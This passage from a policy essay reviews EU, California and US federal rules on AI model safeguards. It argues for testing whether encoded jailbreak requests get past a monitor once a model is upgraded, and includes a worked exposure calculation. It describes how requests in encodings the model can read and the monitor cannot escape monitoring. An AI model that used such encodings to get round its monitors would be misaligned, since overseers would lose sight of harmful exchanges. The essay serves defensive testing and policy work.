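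The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to safeguards robust enough to withstand pressure such as jailbreaking, given how they release the model. The code's examples include filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, and limiting early access to vetted users. It doesn't set a limit on how often attacks may succeed. Developers also have to update their risk report if a change in the model undermines its conclusions, which comes close to requiring new tests after an upgrade. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers that break the Act.

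California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Since January 2026 it has required large developers of models trained with the most computing power to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model of this kind. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone generally wouldn't count as a critical safety incident. The law lets developers choose their own safeguards, but the state can penalise them for breaking their published promises.

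US federal policy is harder to describe because the government has kept much of it secret. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the government can get up to 30 days of access to a covered model before its developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order sets up a government benchmark of dangerous capability, which a licensing system would need.

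Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release it. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview. Those developers may therefore have to meet expectations that only their larger competitors have read.

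"Voluntary" may not be the right word for this system. The export controls on Fable came ten days after the order, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after that. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary system of advance approval, and the Center for American Progress, usually well to its left, reaches much the same conclusion. The Center wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. A public standard would help developers prepare and let outsiders check whether officials were treating competitors alike.

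### Two tests to add

None of the published rules clearly requires the measurements that would be most useful for disguised requests. One is a separate count of comprehension failures, because a safe result that depends on the model misunderstanding a request no longer holds once the model learns to read the encoding. A developer that reports an attack success rate for encoded requests should also report how many requests the model failed to understand, how many it understood and refused, and how it treated matching harmless requests.

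The second test should take place whenever a developer upgrades the model without upgrading its monitor. Suppose that an old model decodes 10% of requests in some encoding and its successor decodes 90%. Both refuse half of what they decode and give answers with a usefulness of 0.8. The monitor can read 20% of the exchanges the model understands, blocks 95% of those, and blocks none of the rest. Using the earlier formula, exposure rises from

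$$0.10 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times (1-0.19) \approx 0.032$$

to about 0.292. It becomes nine times as high even though the monitor performs exactly as well as before. To bring exposure back down without changing the model, the monitor would have to read about 96% of the exchanges. A developer that retested only the monitor would see no problem.

Testers could do most of this without dangerous material. They would first give the model harmless encoded questions with known answers, and check whether the monitor could recognise the subject of the same texts. They would need to try harmful requests only in encodings that the model could read and the monitor couldn't. They should use fresh encodings each time and keep them private, since a fixed public list would go out of date and show attackers which encodings to try.

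More reasoning time or a tool for running code can also count as an upgrade, because it may let the same model read text that it couldn't read before. Developers should also test any weaker model that answers requests a classifier has blocked, because those are the requests that looked suspicious. For example, when Fable 5 returned, its blocked cyber requests went to Opus 4.8.

Outside testers would make the results more credible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a ranking for which FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Cost is a better measure than pass or fail when every system eventually fails. A similar ranking for encoded requests could report the cost before and after each upgrade, so buyers and regulators could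 see whether the safeguards had kept up.
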